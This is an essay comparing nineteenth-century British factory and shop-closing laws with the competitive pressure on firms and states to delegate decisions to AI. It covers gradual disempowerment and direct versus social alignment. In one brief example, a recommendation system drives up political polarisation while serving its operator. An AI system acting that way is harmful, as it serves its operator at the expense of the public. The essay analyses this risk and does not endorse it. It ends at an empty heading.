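# Labor standards, factory laws and trade rules as precedents for limiting competitive delegation to AI

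## Why can one employer not raise standards alone?

A labor standard is a rule that sets a minimum condition of work, such as a limit on daily hours or a minimum age for employment. Britain began setting such rules for its textile mills in the early nineteenth century, and other industrial countries followed. In 1919 governments founded the International Labour Organization (ILO) to draw up international standards, on which governments, employers and workers all vote. Later, some governments began granting or withdrawing access to their markets according to how other countries treated their workers.

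An employer who wanted to shorten the working day or stop employing children had to sell in the same market as employers who did neither. If shorter hours made cloth more expensive to produce, the employer lost orders and might soon have to return to long hours or close. Employers throughout a trade could therefore dislike a practice and still continue it for decades. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party gains by breaking a restraint that all would be better off keeping.

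### Handing decisions to AI because rivals do

Firms and states may now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Competitive delegation here means handing decisions to AI because rivals do so, even where all would prefer that none did. For example, a company whose rivals let AI systems set prices, screen applicants or plan production may have to do the same to keep up. People worry that this will lead to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. This could happen without any AI system rebelling. Markets and governments serve people tolerably well in part because they depend on people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Each act of delegation slightly weakens that dependence, and it may not look like a mistake to whoever makes the decision.

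Among states, the pressure is clearest in military affairs. In the US Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued in January, the Secretary of War described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memorandum orders work on AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. It sets a target of fielding new models within 30 days of their public release and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officers may well keep making the final decisions under this policy, but a rival government that reads the memorandum has one more reason to also treat slowness as the greater danger.

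There is some experimental evidence that firms plan to invest more in AI when they expect their rivals to do so, though it measures investment rather than delegated decisions. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without borders?*, asked about 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries what share of similar firms had already invested in AI. Most guessed too low. The researchers then gave a random half the true figures. Those firms planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, against 8.33% among firms that received no figures. A one-point increase in the percentage of domestic rivals that a firm expected to invest in AI raised the share of its own investment planned for AI by 0.57 percentage points.

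Firms may have responded this way because they feared falling behind, or because their rivals' spending suggested that the technology pays. The experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations, although the response was stronger in less concentrated markets, as the first would predict. An earlier experiment with roughly 3,000 Italian firms, which the Harvard Business School AI Institute summarized in *Competing in the Dark*, found that news of rivals' adoption raised plans to buy robots but hardly changed plans for AI. About half of those firms already meant to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an effect, and the researchers also suggest that a rival's trial of an unproven tool is hard to interpret. On this evidence, rivals influence AI spending in some settings, but it is unclear how far they also influence firms to hand decisions over to AI.

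Better engineering would not remove the pressure to delegate, because that pressure comes from competition between firms. Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), calls an AI system aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, a property now known as intent alignment. If engineers achieved this completely, managers trying to defend their firms' market share would each have a more dependable tool for doing so, but their firms would still be competing. If anything, managers would find it easier to hand decisions to a reliable system than to an unreliable one.

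Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues its operator's goals, even if this harms other people, while a socially aligned system takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a recommendation system does what its operator asked by keeping users engaged on a social network, but it also sharply increases political polarization. The operator learns this and leaves it running. Korinek and Balwit also point out that delegation is useful only if the delegate has discretion, since a more capable agent needs some freedom to use its abilities. A firm that insists on human review of every decision therefore loses some of the speed it bought the system for, which puts it at a competitive disadvantage, much as a shorter working day did for employers.

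An operator who practices restraint alone loses by it, even if they fully understand that mutual restraint would be better. Well-aligned AI advisers could warn operators where the race is heading, but a warning would not change those payoffs. The advisers might also help operators negotiate a way out, perhaps through agreements that human diplomats would miss. However, more capable negotiators might drive harder bargains, or commit in advance to positions that rule out a settlement. It is an open question whether collective action problems get easier or harder as all the parties become more capable.

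### Mill's nine-hours argument

The English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill gave a classic description of why people can want a restraint but be unable to practice it. In a chapter on the limits of government in *Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, he accepts as a general rule that people understand their own interests better than the state does, then lists exceptions. The fourth covers cases where people judge their interests correctly but can act on that judgment only together, and can act together only if the law backs their agreement.

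Mill uses factory hours as his example. Suppose that cutting the day from ten hours to nine would benefit workers as a whole, because they would earn as much, or nearly as much, for the shorter day, and that they all know this. A workman who refuses the tenth hour while others work it will either find no employment or lose a tenth of his wages, so he has no reason to go first. A general agreement does not solve the problem either. Once nearly everyone stops at nine hours, a man who works ten earns the full day's wage that the others' restraint has secured, plus an extra hour's pay. If the daily wage is ten pence, he takes home about eleven.

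Mill concedes that a few men working longer hours would do no harm, and he would have preferred a change of custom that left anyone free to do so. But too many would probably accept the offer of longer hours. Once some chose to work longer, others would soon have to, until everyone was back at ten hours for no more than the old wage. Public opinion could prevent this only if it were about as strict as law. The workers might therefore need to make their agreement binding, with a penalty for breaking it, so that each could be sure his competitors were keeping to it.

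Mill discussed the nine-hour day "without prejudging the particular point" and said he would not, in the circumstances of his time, recommend a law to impose it. He treated whether hours could fall without lowering wages or losing some markets for the goods as a question of fact to settle case by case. A few pages earlier, he had objected to special limits on women's factory work. He was defending the form of the argument, which he thought applied well beyond factories. For example, settlers in a new colony might all gain if each waited before claiming land, but none gains by waiting alone. He thought even laws against robbery rest on this argument, because even if everyone agrees that nobody should rob, it is not in anyone's interest to refrain while others are free to rob him.

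### Ten hours or twelve

Mill's reasoning about competing workers also applies to their employers. Karl Marx later emphasized that competition forced long hours on manufacturers whatever their personal wishes. Suppose a town has identical cotton mills whose owners each choose a ten-hour or a twelve-hour day. If all run twelve hours, the extra cloth lowers the price and each earns a profit of 6. If all run ten, each earns 8. A mill that runs twelve hours while the rest run ten sells more cloth at the higher price and earns 10. A mill that runs ten while the rest run twelve sells less cloth at the lower price, with the same rent and machinery costs, and earns 3.

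| Profit of one mill | All the others run 10 hours | All the others run 12 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| It runs 10 hours | 8 | 3 |
| It runs 12 hours | 10 | 6 |

If the other mills run ten hours, an owner earns 10 by running twelve and 8 by running ten. If the others run twelve, the owner earns 6 by running twelve and 3 by running ten. Twelve hours is more profitable whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy, so every mill runs twelve hours and earns 6, when each could have earned 8 if all had run ten. This can happen even if no owner is greedy or badly informed. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a formal model in which automation is also a dominant strategy, so voluntary agreements among firms to limit it are not self-enforcing. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents and concludes that institutions must change the payoffs.

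Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has faced a problem like that of the lone ten-hour mill. In 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to introduce stricter safeguards as its models grew more capable, and hoped that competitors would follow. Anthropic (2026), the company's account of the policy's third version, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also reports that the company could manage the safeguards it had introduced so far, but thought the stricter ones planned for later might be impossible without collective action. The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace." Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic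 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

The case concerns building AI, not delegating decisions to it, and the explanation comes from a company with a commercial interest in going ahead. Rivals were also not the only obstacle, because Anthropic cites one security standard that no one could have met at the time, even without competitors. But the early safeguards suggest that a firm can raise a standard alone while the cost is modest. In the cotton town, the equivalent would be a different table, in which the lone ten-hour mill earned nearly as much as its neighbors and a conscientious owner could cover the difference.

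### What a fine has to do

Now suppose that the town forbids the twelve-hour day. Let *F* be the fine and *p* the probability that an inspector catches a mill that breaks the rule. An owner who cares only about profit will obey when the expected fine, *p* × *F*, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. That gain is 10 − 8 = 2 when the other mills comply and 6 − 3 = 3 when they do not. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine must therefore exceed 20 in the first case and 30 in the second. These are large sums for a mill that earns 10 in its best year, and magistrates may hesitate to impose them. If more inspectors raised the chance of detection to one in two, fines just above 4 and 6 would be enough.

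On these figures, the rule is cheaper to enforce once others obey it. Suppose that profits change in a straight line as *s*, the share of the other mills running ten hours, rises. A mill running twelve hours earns 6 + 4*s* and a mill running ten earns 3 + 5*s*, so the gain from breaking the rule is 3 − *s*, which shrinks as more mills comply. If the fine is 25 and the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected fine is 2.5. It then pays to comply if more than half of the other mills do, and to break the rule if fewer than half do. With the same law and the same inspectors, most owners may end up obeying or most may end up evading, depending on what they expect of each other at the start. A government might therefore need a period of strict enforcement to establish the rule, but could spend less on maintaining it afterwards.

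This result depends on the payoffs. Mill assumed the opposite, that the gain from breaking the nine-hour agreement grows as more people keep it. The town example matches his case if the lone twelve-hour mill earns 12 instead of 10. The gain from cheating in a compliant town is then 4, and the fine must exceed 40 instead of 20. The result turns on whether compliers or cheats benefit more from other people's restraint. In the original table, a town's move to ten hours raises a complying mill's earnings from 3 to 8 and a cheating mill's only from 6 to 10, so compliance reinforces itself. If cheats benefit more than compliers, the incentive to cheat is strongest when compliance is most widespread.

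### Floors, holdouts and rivals' costs

A law of this kind creates a common floor, a minimum standard that binds all competitors at once. An owner can sincerely vote for a rule that he would break if he could, because the vote decides whether every owner gets a payoff of 8 or every owner gets 6. Without the law, he chooses only his own hours, and his choice is between 8 and 10 or between 3 and 6, depending on what his competitors do.

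The floor protects firms only if it also covers their competitors. Suppose a mill just over the town boundary sells in the same market and keeps its twelve-hour day. It is a holdout, meaning a firm or state that stays outside an agreement and may profit from others' restraint. It earns 10 and risks no fine. One such mill would do the others little harm, but many would push the law-abiding mills toward the profit of 3 that the lone reformer earned before. How wide a floor must be therefore depends on where firms' effective rivals are. In the European experiment, Baumann and colleagues found no statistically significant response to beliefs about AI investment by foreign firms, even inside the single market. If delegation followed the same pattern, a national rule would relieve more of the pressure on ordinary firms than one might expect, but it would do little for armies, whose rivals are foreign.

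Leakage is the movement of a restricted practice to places, firms or forms of work that the rule does not reach. It can happen even when all the original mills comply. An owner may keep the factory to ten hours but send unfinished yarn to cottages, where families work on it until midnight. Every mill then passes inspection, but people in the district work almost as many long hours as before.

Finally, the mills may differ. Suppose one owner has installed faster machines and would earn 9 if every mill ran ten hours a day, compared with 8 if every mill ran twelve. The owners of older machines depend on the long day and would earn 4 under the shorter one, compared with 6 now. The first owner has good reason to campaign for a ten-hour law, and may give humanitarian reasons for it, but the law no longer solves a collective action problem, because most of the mills lose by it. Economists call this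 raising rivals' costs, which means supporting a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself. Workers may benefit just as much from such a law as from one that solves a collective action problem. Mill owners might petition for shorter hours in either case, so one would have to know which owners signed and what machines they ran to tell the two apart.

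## Who backed the British factory laws, and how were they enforced?

Historians know which mill owners campaigned for and against the British factory laws, what machines many of them ran and, in a few cases, what profits they recorded in private. Parliament passed the first of these laws in 1802. By 1850 it had restricted women and young people in textile mills to working between set hours of the day.

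| Act | Main limits | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices: 12 hours a day, no night work | Local visitors whom county magistrates appointed |
| 1819 | Cotton mills: no children under 9, and 12 hours a day from 9 to 16 | No dedicated officials |
| 1833 | Most textile mills: no children under 9, 48 hours a week under 13, 69 hours a week under 18 | Four inspectors, who could try cases themselves |
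| 1844 | Children of 8 to 12: 6.5 hours a day, with 3 hours of school; women: 12 hours a day | Inspectors, who took cases to local magistrates |
| 1847 | Women and under-18s: 10 hours a day | As in 1844 |
| 1850 | Women and under-18s: a fixed working day and 60 hours a week | As in 1844 |

### Laws without inspectors

The 1802 Act protected only apprentices, mostly orphans and pauper children whom parishes had sent to remote water-powered mills. Each county's magistrates had to appoint two visitors a year, unconnected with any mill, to inspect the factories. The 1819 Act covered other children in cotton mills, and an 1831 Act limited everyone under 18 to twelve hours, but Parliament gave no official the job of checking compliance. Parliament admitted in the *Factories Act 1833* that counties had not properly run the visitor system and that employers had evaded the law, partly because no officer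 had a special duty to enforce it. *Creative accounting in the British Industrial Revolution* (Toms and Shepherd, 2013) found no record of any visit to Quarry Bank, a water-powered mill in Cheshire, although its owner, Samuel Greg, was one of the largest employers of child labor.

The 1833 Act created four paid inspectors. They could enter a working mill at any hour of the day or night, question anyone there under oath, demand registers, issue binding rules and try offenders themselves. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi 1994) cites an 1835 survey of 982 mills in England and Scotland, or about 245 for each inspector before counting any in Ireland. The inspectors' assistants could enter a mill's schoolroom or counting-house, but not the rooms where manufacturing took place. England had no civil register of births until 1837, so a surgeon had to certify that a child had the strength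 and appearance of a nine-year-old. According to *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli 1980), the inspectors did not begin to enforce the law until after a factory census in 1835.

Even so, mill owners now had to deal with officials who did not owe their posts to local employers and who learned, mill by mill, how people evaded the rules. The inspectors reported to a minister twice a year, which gave Parliament a regular account of what the law had failed to stop. Leonard Horner, the most prominent inspector, came to support a shorter day and worked with the reformers on their ten-hours bill of 1844.

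### Steam mills against water mills

Many historians have treated the 1833 Act as a humanitarian reform. Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argued instead that leading textile manufacturers wanted it because it would restrict output, raise prices and increase the earnings of the mills it affected least. These were large steam-powered mills, mostly in towns. Rural water-powered mills employed a higher proportion of children, so they lost more when the law cut children's hours. They also had to stop during droughts and floods, and made up the time by working longer days afterwards. Steam mills could run every day, so they had less need for very long days.

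This is a case of raising rivals' costs. Suppose a given weight of yarn costs every mill 100 to make and sells for 110. The Act raises the cost to 102 in a steam mill and 104 in a water mill, and the price rises to 113 because output falls. The steam mill's margin grows from 10 to 11, while the water mill's falls to 9.

Marvel was right that water mills used more children. Nardinelli found no reliable national figures, but returns from individual districts imply that the proportion of children in 1835 was between 50 and 200 percent higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones. Even at the low end of that range, the proportion was 21 percent in water mills and 14 percent in steam mills. Marvel was also right about lost time. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, describes workers who alternated between idleness and unpaid extra hours, and calls the small mills and water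 mills the worst in every respect. But if children suffered most in water mills, a humanitarian would also have favored a law that fell hardest on those mills, so we cannot tell what the law's supporters intended from who bore the cost alone.

Parliament also gave water mills some relief. A mill that lost time to drought or flood could make it up within six months by working three extra hours a week, so recovering a twelve-hour day took four weeks. The concession was small, but steam-mill owners trying to hurt their rivals would have had no reason to offer it.

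The Act may also have had less effect than Marvel's argument requires, because children's share of the workforce had been falling for decades. In a 1788 survey that Galbi cites, children made up two-thirds of the workers on powered machinery in 143 water mills. By 1835, people under 18 made up 43 percent of the workforce in the larger survey. Galbi attributes part of the fall to the growing number of adults who had learned factory work as children, while Nardinelli emphasizes rising incomes and better machinery.

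In Manchester, a center of steam spinning, the number of factory workers aged nine to thirteen fell from 21,977 in May 1835 to 10,627 in February 1839, according to a writer of the time cited in *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act* (Özgür, 2012). If the Act caused much of that fall, steam mills also had to adjust substantially. But *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025), which matched factory records with the 1851 census, concludes that the early Acts did not quickly reduce children's factory employment. On Marvel's account, Quarry Bank should have been one of the losers, yet it went on employing children and added power looms in 1836 and the latest spinning machines in 1838.

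Opposition to regulation came from both water-powered and steam-powered mills. Samuel Greg's son, Robert Hyde Greg, managed Quarry Bank and led the opposition. His use of water power fits Marvel's thesis, but the family firm was among the largest in the industry. Holland Hoole, who also opposed regulation, drew his evidence from a steam-powered mill in Manchester. But both men were fighting a bill for a ten-hour day, and steam-mill owners could have opposed that bill and still welcomed the milder law that Parliament passed.

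Adult spinners and landowners also had something to gain. Nassau Senior, an Oxford economist who opposed limits on adults' hours, claimed in 1837 that the spinners were behind the campaign. He argued that they knew Parliament would not limit men's hours, so they publicized the ill-treatment of children in the hope of a ten-hour limit for everyone under 18. Men could not run the machines without these young assistants, he reasoned, and would have to stop too. Karl Polanyi, writing in 1944, credited the landowners, whose rents were at risk from mill owners' demands for cheap food. Özgür checked both views against four books on the factories from the 1830s and 1840s. The two writers friendliest to the owners blamed the spinners, while the other two, one of them Friedrich Engels, pointed to bad working conditions.

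### Greg's evidence and Greg's ledgers

In 1832 a parliamentary committee under Michael Sadler, a sponsor of the ten-hours bill, heard mill workers describe their treatment. Greg and other owners then lobbied successfully for a new commission to visit the manufacturing districts. The reformers expected a whitewash and boycotted the commission, so few witnesses challenged the owners' figures.

Greg told the commission that Quarry Bank had made 880,000 pounds of yarn in the past year for £13,401, not counting the raw cotton. He calculated that under the ten-hours bill it would have made 727,000 pounds for £12,730. Output would have fallen by 17 percent but costs by only 5 percent, so Greg was treating about 71 percent of the costs as fixed, meaning that they did not change with output. Hoole's evidence implied that 23 percent were fixed. On Greg's figures, each pound of yarn would have cost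 about half a penny more, which he called "equal to a good profit."

Toms and Shepherd compared this evidence with the partnership's private ledgers.

| Quarry Bank Mill | Greg's evidence, 1833 | Toms and Shepherd's figures from private accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Annual return on capital | just over 6% | about 10% (average for 1827–1831) |
| Wages as a share of expenses | about 50% | 43% |
| Value of buildings and machinery | £26,000 | £14,300 to £19,200 |
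| Annual sales per £1 of capital | £0.86 | £1.03 to £1.23 |

Some of the gap depends on how one values old machinery, because the partners' books recorded no depreciation before 1831. But Greg also chose his evidence carefully. He used the accounts for 1832, a poor year for trade. Toms and Shepherd point out in *Accounting and social conflict* (2017) that he could have shown the commission the family's much more profitable mill at Bury.

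They also traced to Quarry Bank the low profits that one commissioner, Edward Tufnell, had published for an anonymous business. The figures for 1829 to 1831 match the mill's ledgers exactly. Readers could easily have taken them for independent confirmation of what Greg said. The profits also excluded the rent and interest that the mill paid to its own partners. The commission cited Greg's calculations in its report, and Parliament dropped the ten-hour limit.

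### Senior's last hour

Senior turned the owners' claim into a general argument. He imagined a mill with £100,000 of capital and annual sales of £115,000, running eleven and a half hours a day, or 23 half-hours. Each half-hour therefore brought in £5,000 a year. By his count, the first 20 replaced the capital, the 21st paid for wear on the building and machinery, and the last two produced the net profit of £10,000. He concluded that a law shortening the day by an hour would eliminate the whole profit.

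Senior wrongly assumed that a mill would spend just as much in a shorter day. The profit would vanish only if every cost were fixed, but a mill that stops an hour earlier uses less cotton and coal, and it pays less in wages if it pays by the piece.

Toms and Shepherd show the difference with the accounts of Henry and Edmund Ashworth, mill owners who opposed the ten-hour day and supplied Senior with data. The Ashworths had fixed costs of £2,502 a year and a profit of £2,712, so their sales exceeded variable costs by £5,214. Cutting the week from 69 hours to 60 would reduce that surplus proportionally to £4,534, leaving a profit of £2,032 after fixed costs, 25 percent less than before. That is still a large drop, and it gave them an understandable reason to resist. But the calculation assumes that output falls in proportion to hours and that prices stay the same. Horner took an interest in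 trials at Preston in which shorter hours did not reduce output.

### Owners who wanted a ten-hour law

By the 1840s some mill owners backed the reformers and supplied them with figures. John Fielden's mills in Todmorden, on the border of Lancashire and Yorkshire, had long worked ten-hour days. He wanted a law so that competitors could not undercut firms like his, which is Mill's argument applied to employers. William Kenworthy belonged to an innovative steam-powered firm in Blackburn. Both men worked in weaving districts where power looms had thrown handloom weavers out of work and rioters had attacked machinery in 1826. They hoped that shorter hours would spread the work and calm the towns. Greg and the Ashworths, by contrast, were short of workers and had spent heavily on cottages to attract them, which made idle hours more expensive. These differences explain the owners' positions better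 than their choice of steam or water power does.

Fielden also argued that shorter hours would stop mills bidding up the price of American cotton. This argument is closer to Marvel's picture of manufacturers who wanted to restrict output, but cheaper cotton would have helped every mill, including his rivals'.

Neither side's cost figures were neutral. The reformers put fixed costs at about 0.3 pence per pound of yarn, while the owners' evidence in 1833 had averaged 1.5 pence. Horner, who could ask to see mills' books, arrived at roughly a penny. Kenworthy calculated that the shorter day would add a farthing (a quarter of a penny) to the cost of a yard of cloth, and Fielden asked Parliament whether the industry was really so near ruin. Parliament passed the ten-hour law in 1847. In Toms and Shepherd's samples of cotton firms, the average return on capital rose from 6.6 percent in 1836–1847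 to 11.8 percent in 1849–1860. The industry was expanding fast, so shorter hours may have had nothing to do with the increase, but the collapse that Greg and Senior had predicted did not happen.

### Relays and the fixed day

Under the 1833 Act, young people could work twelve hours at any time between half past five in the morning and half past eight at night, so a mill could run for fifteen hours. Parliament hoped that owners would hire two sets of younger children, each for half a day, leaving the other half free for school. Some owners instead kept the same workers all day and sent them in and out in split shifts. *Factory Acts*, an encyclopedia entry, calls this the false relay system.

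Anyone could see how long a mill ran, but not how long each person in it had worked. One inspector said that "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other." Suppose a mill runs for fifteen hours and the law allows a woman to work for ten. An inspector who finds her at a loom at seven in the evening can't tell whether the mill has broken the law, since she may have rested for five hours that day. To prove an offence, he must establish where she has been since morning, and his witnesses are an overseer who wants to protect the firm and a worker who wants to keep her job.

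Owners used relays to keep their mills running after the ten-hour law came into force, and early in 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled that the existing Acts did not forbid them. Later that year Parliament passed a compromise that allowed women and young people to work only from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. or from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals, and required them to stop at 2 p.m. on Saturdays. This raised the legal week from 58 hours to 60 (*F is for Factories*, a local history page), but the new limit was much easier to enforce.

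If an inspector now found a woman at a loom at half past six in the evening, in a mill on the earlier schedule, he needed no further evidence of a breach. Few mills could run for long without women and young people, so a moving engine or lit windows after closing time gave him reason to suspect a breach and go inside. These signs were not proof, because men could still work at any hour, and until an Act of 1853 owners could keep young children on in the evening to help the men.

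### Magistrates and fines

Catching a breach achieved little if the fine was trivial. The 1833 Act set fines of £1 to £20 for most offences, and allowed less than £1 where the breach was neither wilful nor grossly negligent. But it allowed only one fine a day for each kind of offence, and only one for a repeated offence until the owner had received written notice of a complaint. An owner who overworked fifty children every day for three months might therefore owe a single fine. In the previous section's example of a cotton town, mills obeyed only if the expected fine exceeded the gain from a longer day. Real owners could often expect to gain more from the longer day than they would lose in fines.

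From 1844 the inspectors could no longer try cases themselves and had to take them to local magistrates. Many magistrates owned factories, and they were seldom impartial, according to *Class Agency under Conditions of Self-Enforcement* (Ertürk, 2019). In a list of prosecutions reproduced by The National Archives, for example, William Kirk of Burnley was fined £3 plus £1 in costs for employing two young people without surgeons' certificates. On a second summons he paid only costs, "in consideration of the state of trade." A mill owner near Abergavenny, in Wales, who had kept two young people and two children at work after 2 p.m. on a Saturday, paid costs of £1 14s and no fine. Horner wrote in one of his reports, extracted on The Peel Web, that most mills fairly observed the main provisions, but that he had needed to prosecute in many other cases and expected little improvement until Parliament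 amended the law.

Historians disagree about whether this record amounts to success. A. E. Peacock (1984) described the prosecutions between 1833 and 1855 as successful. Bartrip (1985) questioned that verdict in *Success or failure?*, and Nardinelli (1985) suggested an explanation for the success in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*. Toms and Shepherd group Nardinelli with Marvel as historians who see the fight over the laws as a struggle between rural water-powered mills and urban steam-powered ones. If that is right, a magistrate who owned a steam mill might have been glad to convict a rival, and a high conviction rate would not show that the courts were fair.

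Conviction rates are a poor measure of compliance because inspectors chose which cases to bring. An inspector who knew the local magistrates would drop the cases he expected to lose, so he could win most of the rest even if most offences went unpunished. In the mid-nineteenth century, inspectors reported that early starts, late finishes and underage workers were common, and that fines were too small to stop them.

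### Organized workers as enforcers

Most owners had come to accept the laws by the 1850s, even though fines were low and magistrates unreliable. Ertürk takes an explanation from Karl Marx, who discussed the Factory Acts at length in *Capital* (1867). Marx thought that overwork was wearing out the workforce on which all manufacturers depended, but that none of them could afford to end it alone. The law carried little threat at first because, as Marx remarked, Parliament had not voted a penny to carry the Acts out, and the threat came from workers instead. He saw the normal working day as the product of a long and half-hidden civil war between employers and workers.

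Ertürk models this much like the cotton town, with owners preferring to comply once enough others do. When only the state enforced the law, the expected penalty was small. Organized workers could retaliate against an employer who broke the law, for example by striking, which made the penalty both larger and more likely. Fewer owners then had to comply before the rest found it worthwhile to follow. Even a badly enforced Act could help, because it gave workers a common demand to organize around.

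Some of the history is consistent with union pressure having helped the factory laws succeed. Marx observed that the shorter day took hold first in the large modern industries, where workers were probably better organized. Greg and the Ashworths, who fought the laws hardest, were unusually well protected from unions. Greg's Quarry Bank was an isolated factory village, and the Ashworths had withstood strikes in 1830 and refused to hire union men.

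However, Özgür notes that severe repression kept unions from being a significant pressure group before the 1850s, and most workers could not vote. Large modern mills were also easier to inspect, and could better afford a shorter day, than the small workshops to which some of the work moved. Ertürk does not compare towns with strong and weak unions, so the model shows how workers could have made the laws effective, but not that they did. The fixed working day that Parliament introduced in 1850 would have made violations more likely to be detected even without help from unions, and owners stopped resisting at about the same time.

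## Why did shopkeepers ask for closing laws?

The factory laws did not cover shops. In the 1880s many London shop assistants worked 14 hours a day and longer on Saturdays, and some worked 85 hours a week, about 30 more than factory workers. Parliament had limited hours only for assistants under 18, to 74 a week under an Act of 1886. Most mill owners had resisted shorter hours in 1833, but many shopkeepers wanted Parliament to go further and make them close.

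Suppose a street has ten drapers' shops that each sell £100 of goods a week, £10 of it after eight in the evening. If all ten close at eight and their customers come earlier, each still sells £100. If one stays open and half of the other shops' late customers go there, it sells £145 and the others sell £95 each. Any of the nine can recover the lost £5 and win some of its neighbors' late trade by staying open late too. Once all ten do so, each sells £100 again, but everyone works later.

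Sir John Lubbock, the MP who led the campaign for early closing, made the same argument to the Commons in 1888. According to Hansard's *Early Closing Bill*, the official report of the debate, he expected shops to sell as much tea and cloth as before, only earlier in the evening. He added that the bill would treat all shops alike, and that the objection about foreign competition, which opponents of the factory laws had raised, did not apply.

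### Agreements that one shop could break

Shopkeepers first tried to shorten their hours by agreement. Yorkshire Almanac's *Leeds retailers agree to early closing* describes a public meeting in 1853 at which Leeds tradesmen pledged to close at eight in summer and seven in winter. Such agreements broke down once someone saw a chance to profit by staying open. Lubbock described a district of South London where 250 drapers had agreed to close early. A newcomer then opened a shop and kept it open late. His neighbor followed, then others, and within weeks only the members of the organizing committee were still closing early. They resolved that only legislation would work.

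Lubbock had many figures showing that shopkeepers wanted a law. In Holloway, 95 percent of more than 400 tradesmen favored closing at eight. In Liverpool, 1,770 shops were in favor and 200 against. Campaigners collected much of this evidence, which may overstate support, since it is easy to tell a neighbor with a petition that you want shorter hours. But the Early Closing Association, which had long preferred voluntary action, changed its position after it canvassed 2,000 small shopkeepers in the poorest and latest-closing parts of London and found a substantial majority for the bill.

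John Blundell Maple, an MP with 25 years in the retail trade, led the opposition to a bill that would have closed most shops at eight on five nights a week and at ten on the sixth. His own firm had once stayed open until ten and now closed at seven on most nights, so he saw no need for compulsion. He said many Londoners finished work at seven or later and would have at most an hour to get home and shop. He also ridiculed the exemptions, which would have let a shop sell a hot sausage after eight but not a cold one. The Commons rejected the bill.

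### Two-thirds of the shops

The Shop Hours Act 1904 left each district to decide whether to seek a closing order. The council first had to accept that there was a case for one and make its own inquiries. The occupiers of at least two-thirds of the affected shops had to agree, and the Home Office then had to confirm the order and lay it before Parliament. In the debate on the bill, recorded in Hansard's *Second Reading*, the minister responsible said that a minority, "sometimes consisting of one man," could keep whole districts open.

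The Act regulated when shops closed, not how long their assistants worked. Some MPs wanted to limit working hours too, but the minister replied that it would take an army of spies to learn whether assistants were still at work behind a closed door. Factory inspectors had faced the same difficulty when factories employed workers in relays. Closing times were easier to check because anyone passing could see whether a shop was open to customers, and rival shopkeepers had good reason to look.

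Few districts managed to use the Act. By March 1906 the Home Office had confirmed 49 orders in England and Wales, most of them for barbers and hairdressers (Hansard, 1906). According to the Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, there were 112 by May 1907, covering about 9,000 shops and perhaps 15,000 people, when the two countries had some 800,000 shop assistants (Hansard, 1907). All but 20 of these orders applied to a single trade. A town's hairdressers were few, ran similar businesses and faced little competition from other kinds of shop, which may be why they found it easier to agree.

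The voting rule made closing orders harder to get. In Sunderland, 104 of about 118 hairdressers signed a petition for an order, and in the ballot 67 voted for it and 25 against. That was 73 percent of the votes, but the council refused the order after also counting 29 people who had not voted, according to a question to the Home Secretary in Hansard (1907). In Dover, 24 of 28 hairdressers applied, and the council said they had not made out a case. An order was easier to end than to start, because a council had to ask for its withdrawal once a simple majority of the shopkeepers opposed it.

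Boundaries between local authorities caused further trouble. Lubbock had warned in 1888 that if Manchester alone closed its shops at eight, late customers would go to shops just outside the city. Under the 1904 Act, neighboring Salford obtained an order but had to give it up because Manchester would not follow. London had 29 authorities, so a shopkeeper might have to close while a competitor across the street stayed open. In Glasgow, by contrast, one order covered 48 trades, with closing at eight on weekdays and ten on Saturdays. Gladstone had heard that it applied to 14,700 shops, though he would not vouch for the number.

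### A national closing hour

In Hansard's *Shops Bill* (1911), Charles Masterman, a Home Office minister, told the Commons why he thought the Act had failed. He said many small shopkeepers lived on the trade left over when larger shops closed, so they voted against closing orders. Shopkeepers also distrusted one another, and few wanted to take the lead. Some councils refused orders that almost every trader in town had requested. The government proposed to send officials to bring shopkeepers together and draft orders for them, and to limit assistants to 60 hours a week. Parliament dropped the 60-hour limit but gave assistants a weekly half-day off.

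Local orders then became much more common. By early 1924 the Home Office had confirmed 1,086 closing and half-holiday orders under a 1912 Act, according to Hansard (1924). It had completely revoked 98 of them, but new orders had replaced all but four of those. The voting system could evidently work in many places, although these figures include half-holidays, which may have been easier to agree on than an earlier closing time every night.

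Shopkeepers had failed for decades to agree on a closing hour before the First World War produced a national one. In October 1916 the government, short of fuel for lighting, ordered shops to close at seven on most evenings. MPs protested that this would ruin small traders, and two days later the government changed the hour to eight, with a later closing on Saturdays. Shopkeepers did not vote on the restrictions. Parliament continued them through temporary Acts in 1920 and 1921, and in 1928, after twelve years of national closing hours, it took up a bill to make them permanent. Hansard (1928) reports that the bill passed the Commons without a division.

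The 1928 bill originally let any shop stay open late if only its owner worked there. Its sponsor argued that such an owner exploited nobody, and spoke of disabled veterans and widows whom charities or friends had set up in small shops. In Hansard (1928), he read out a complaint from a Manchester tobacconist who had to close at eight. Nearby cigarette machines took five to ten shillings a night after that, which the tobacconist thought he would otherwise have earned. The Home Secretary opposed the exemption because a shop with no assistants could still draw customers from shops with assistants, whose owners would then want to reopen too.

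### Who had no vote

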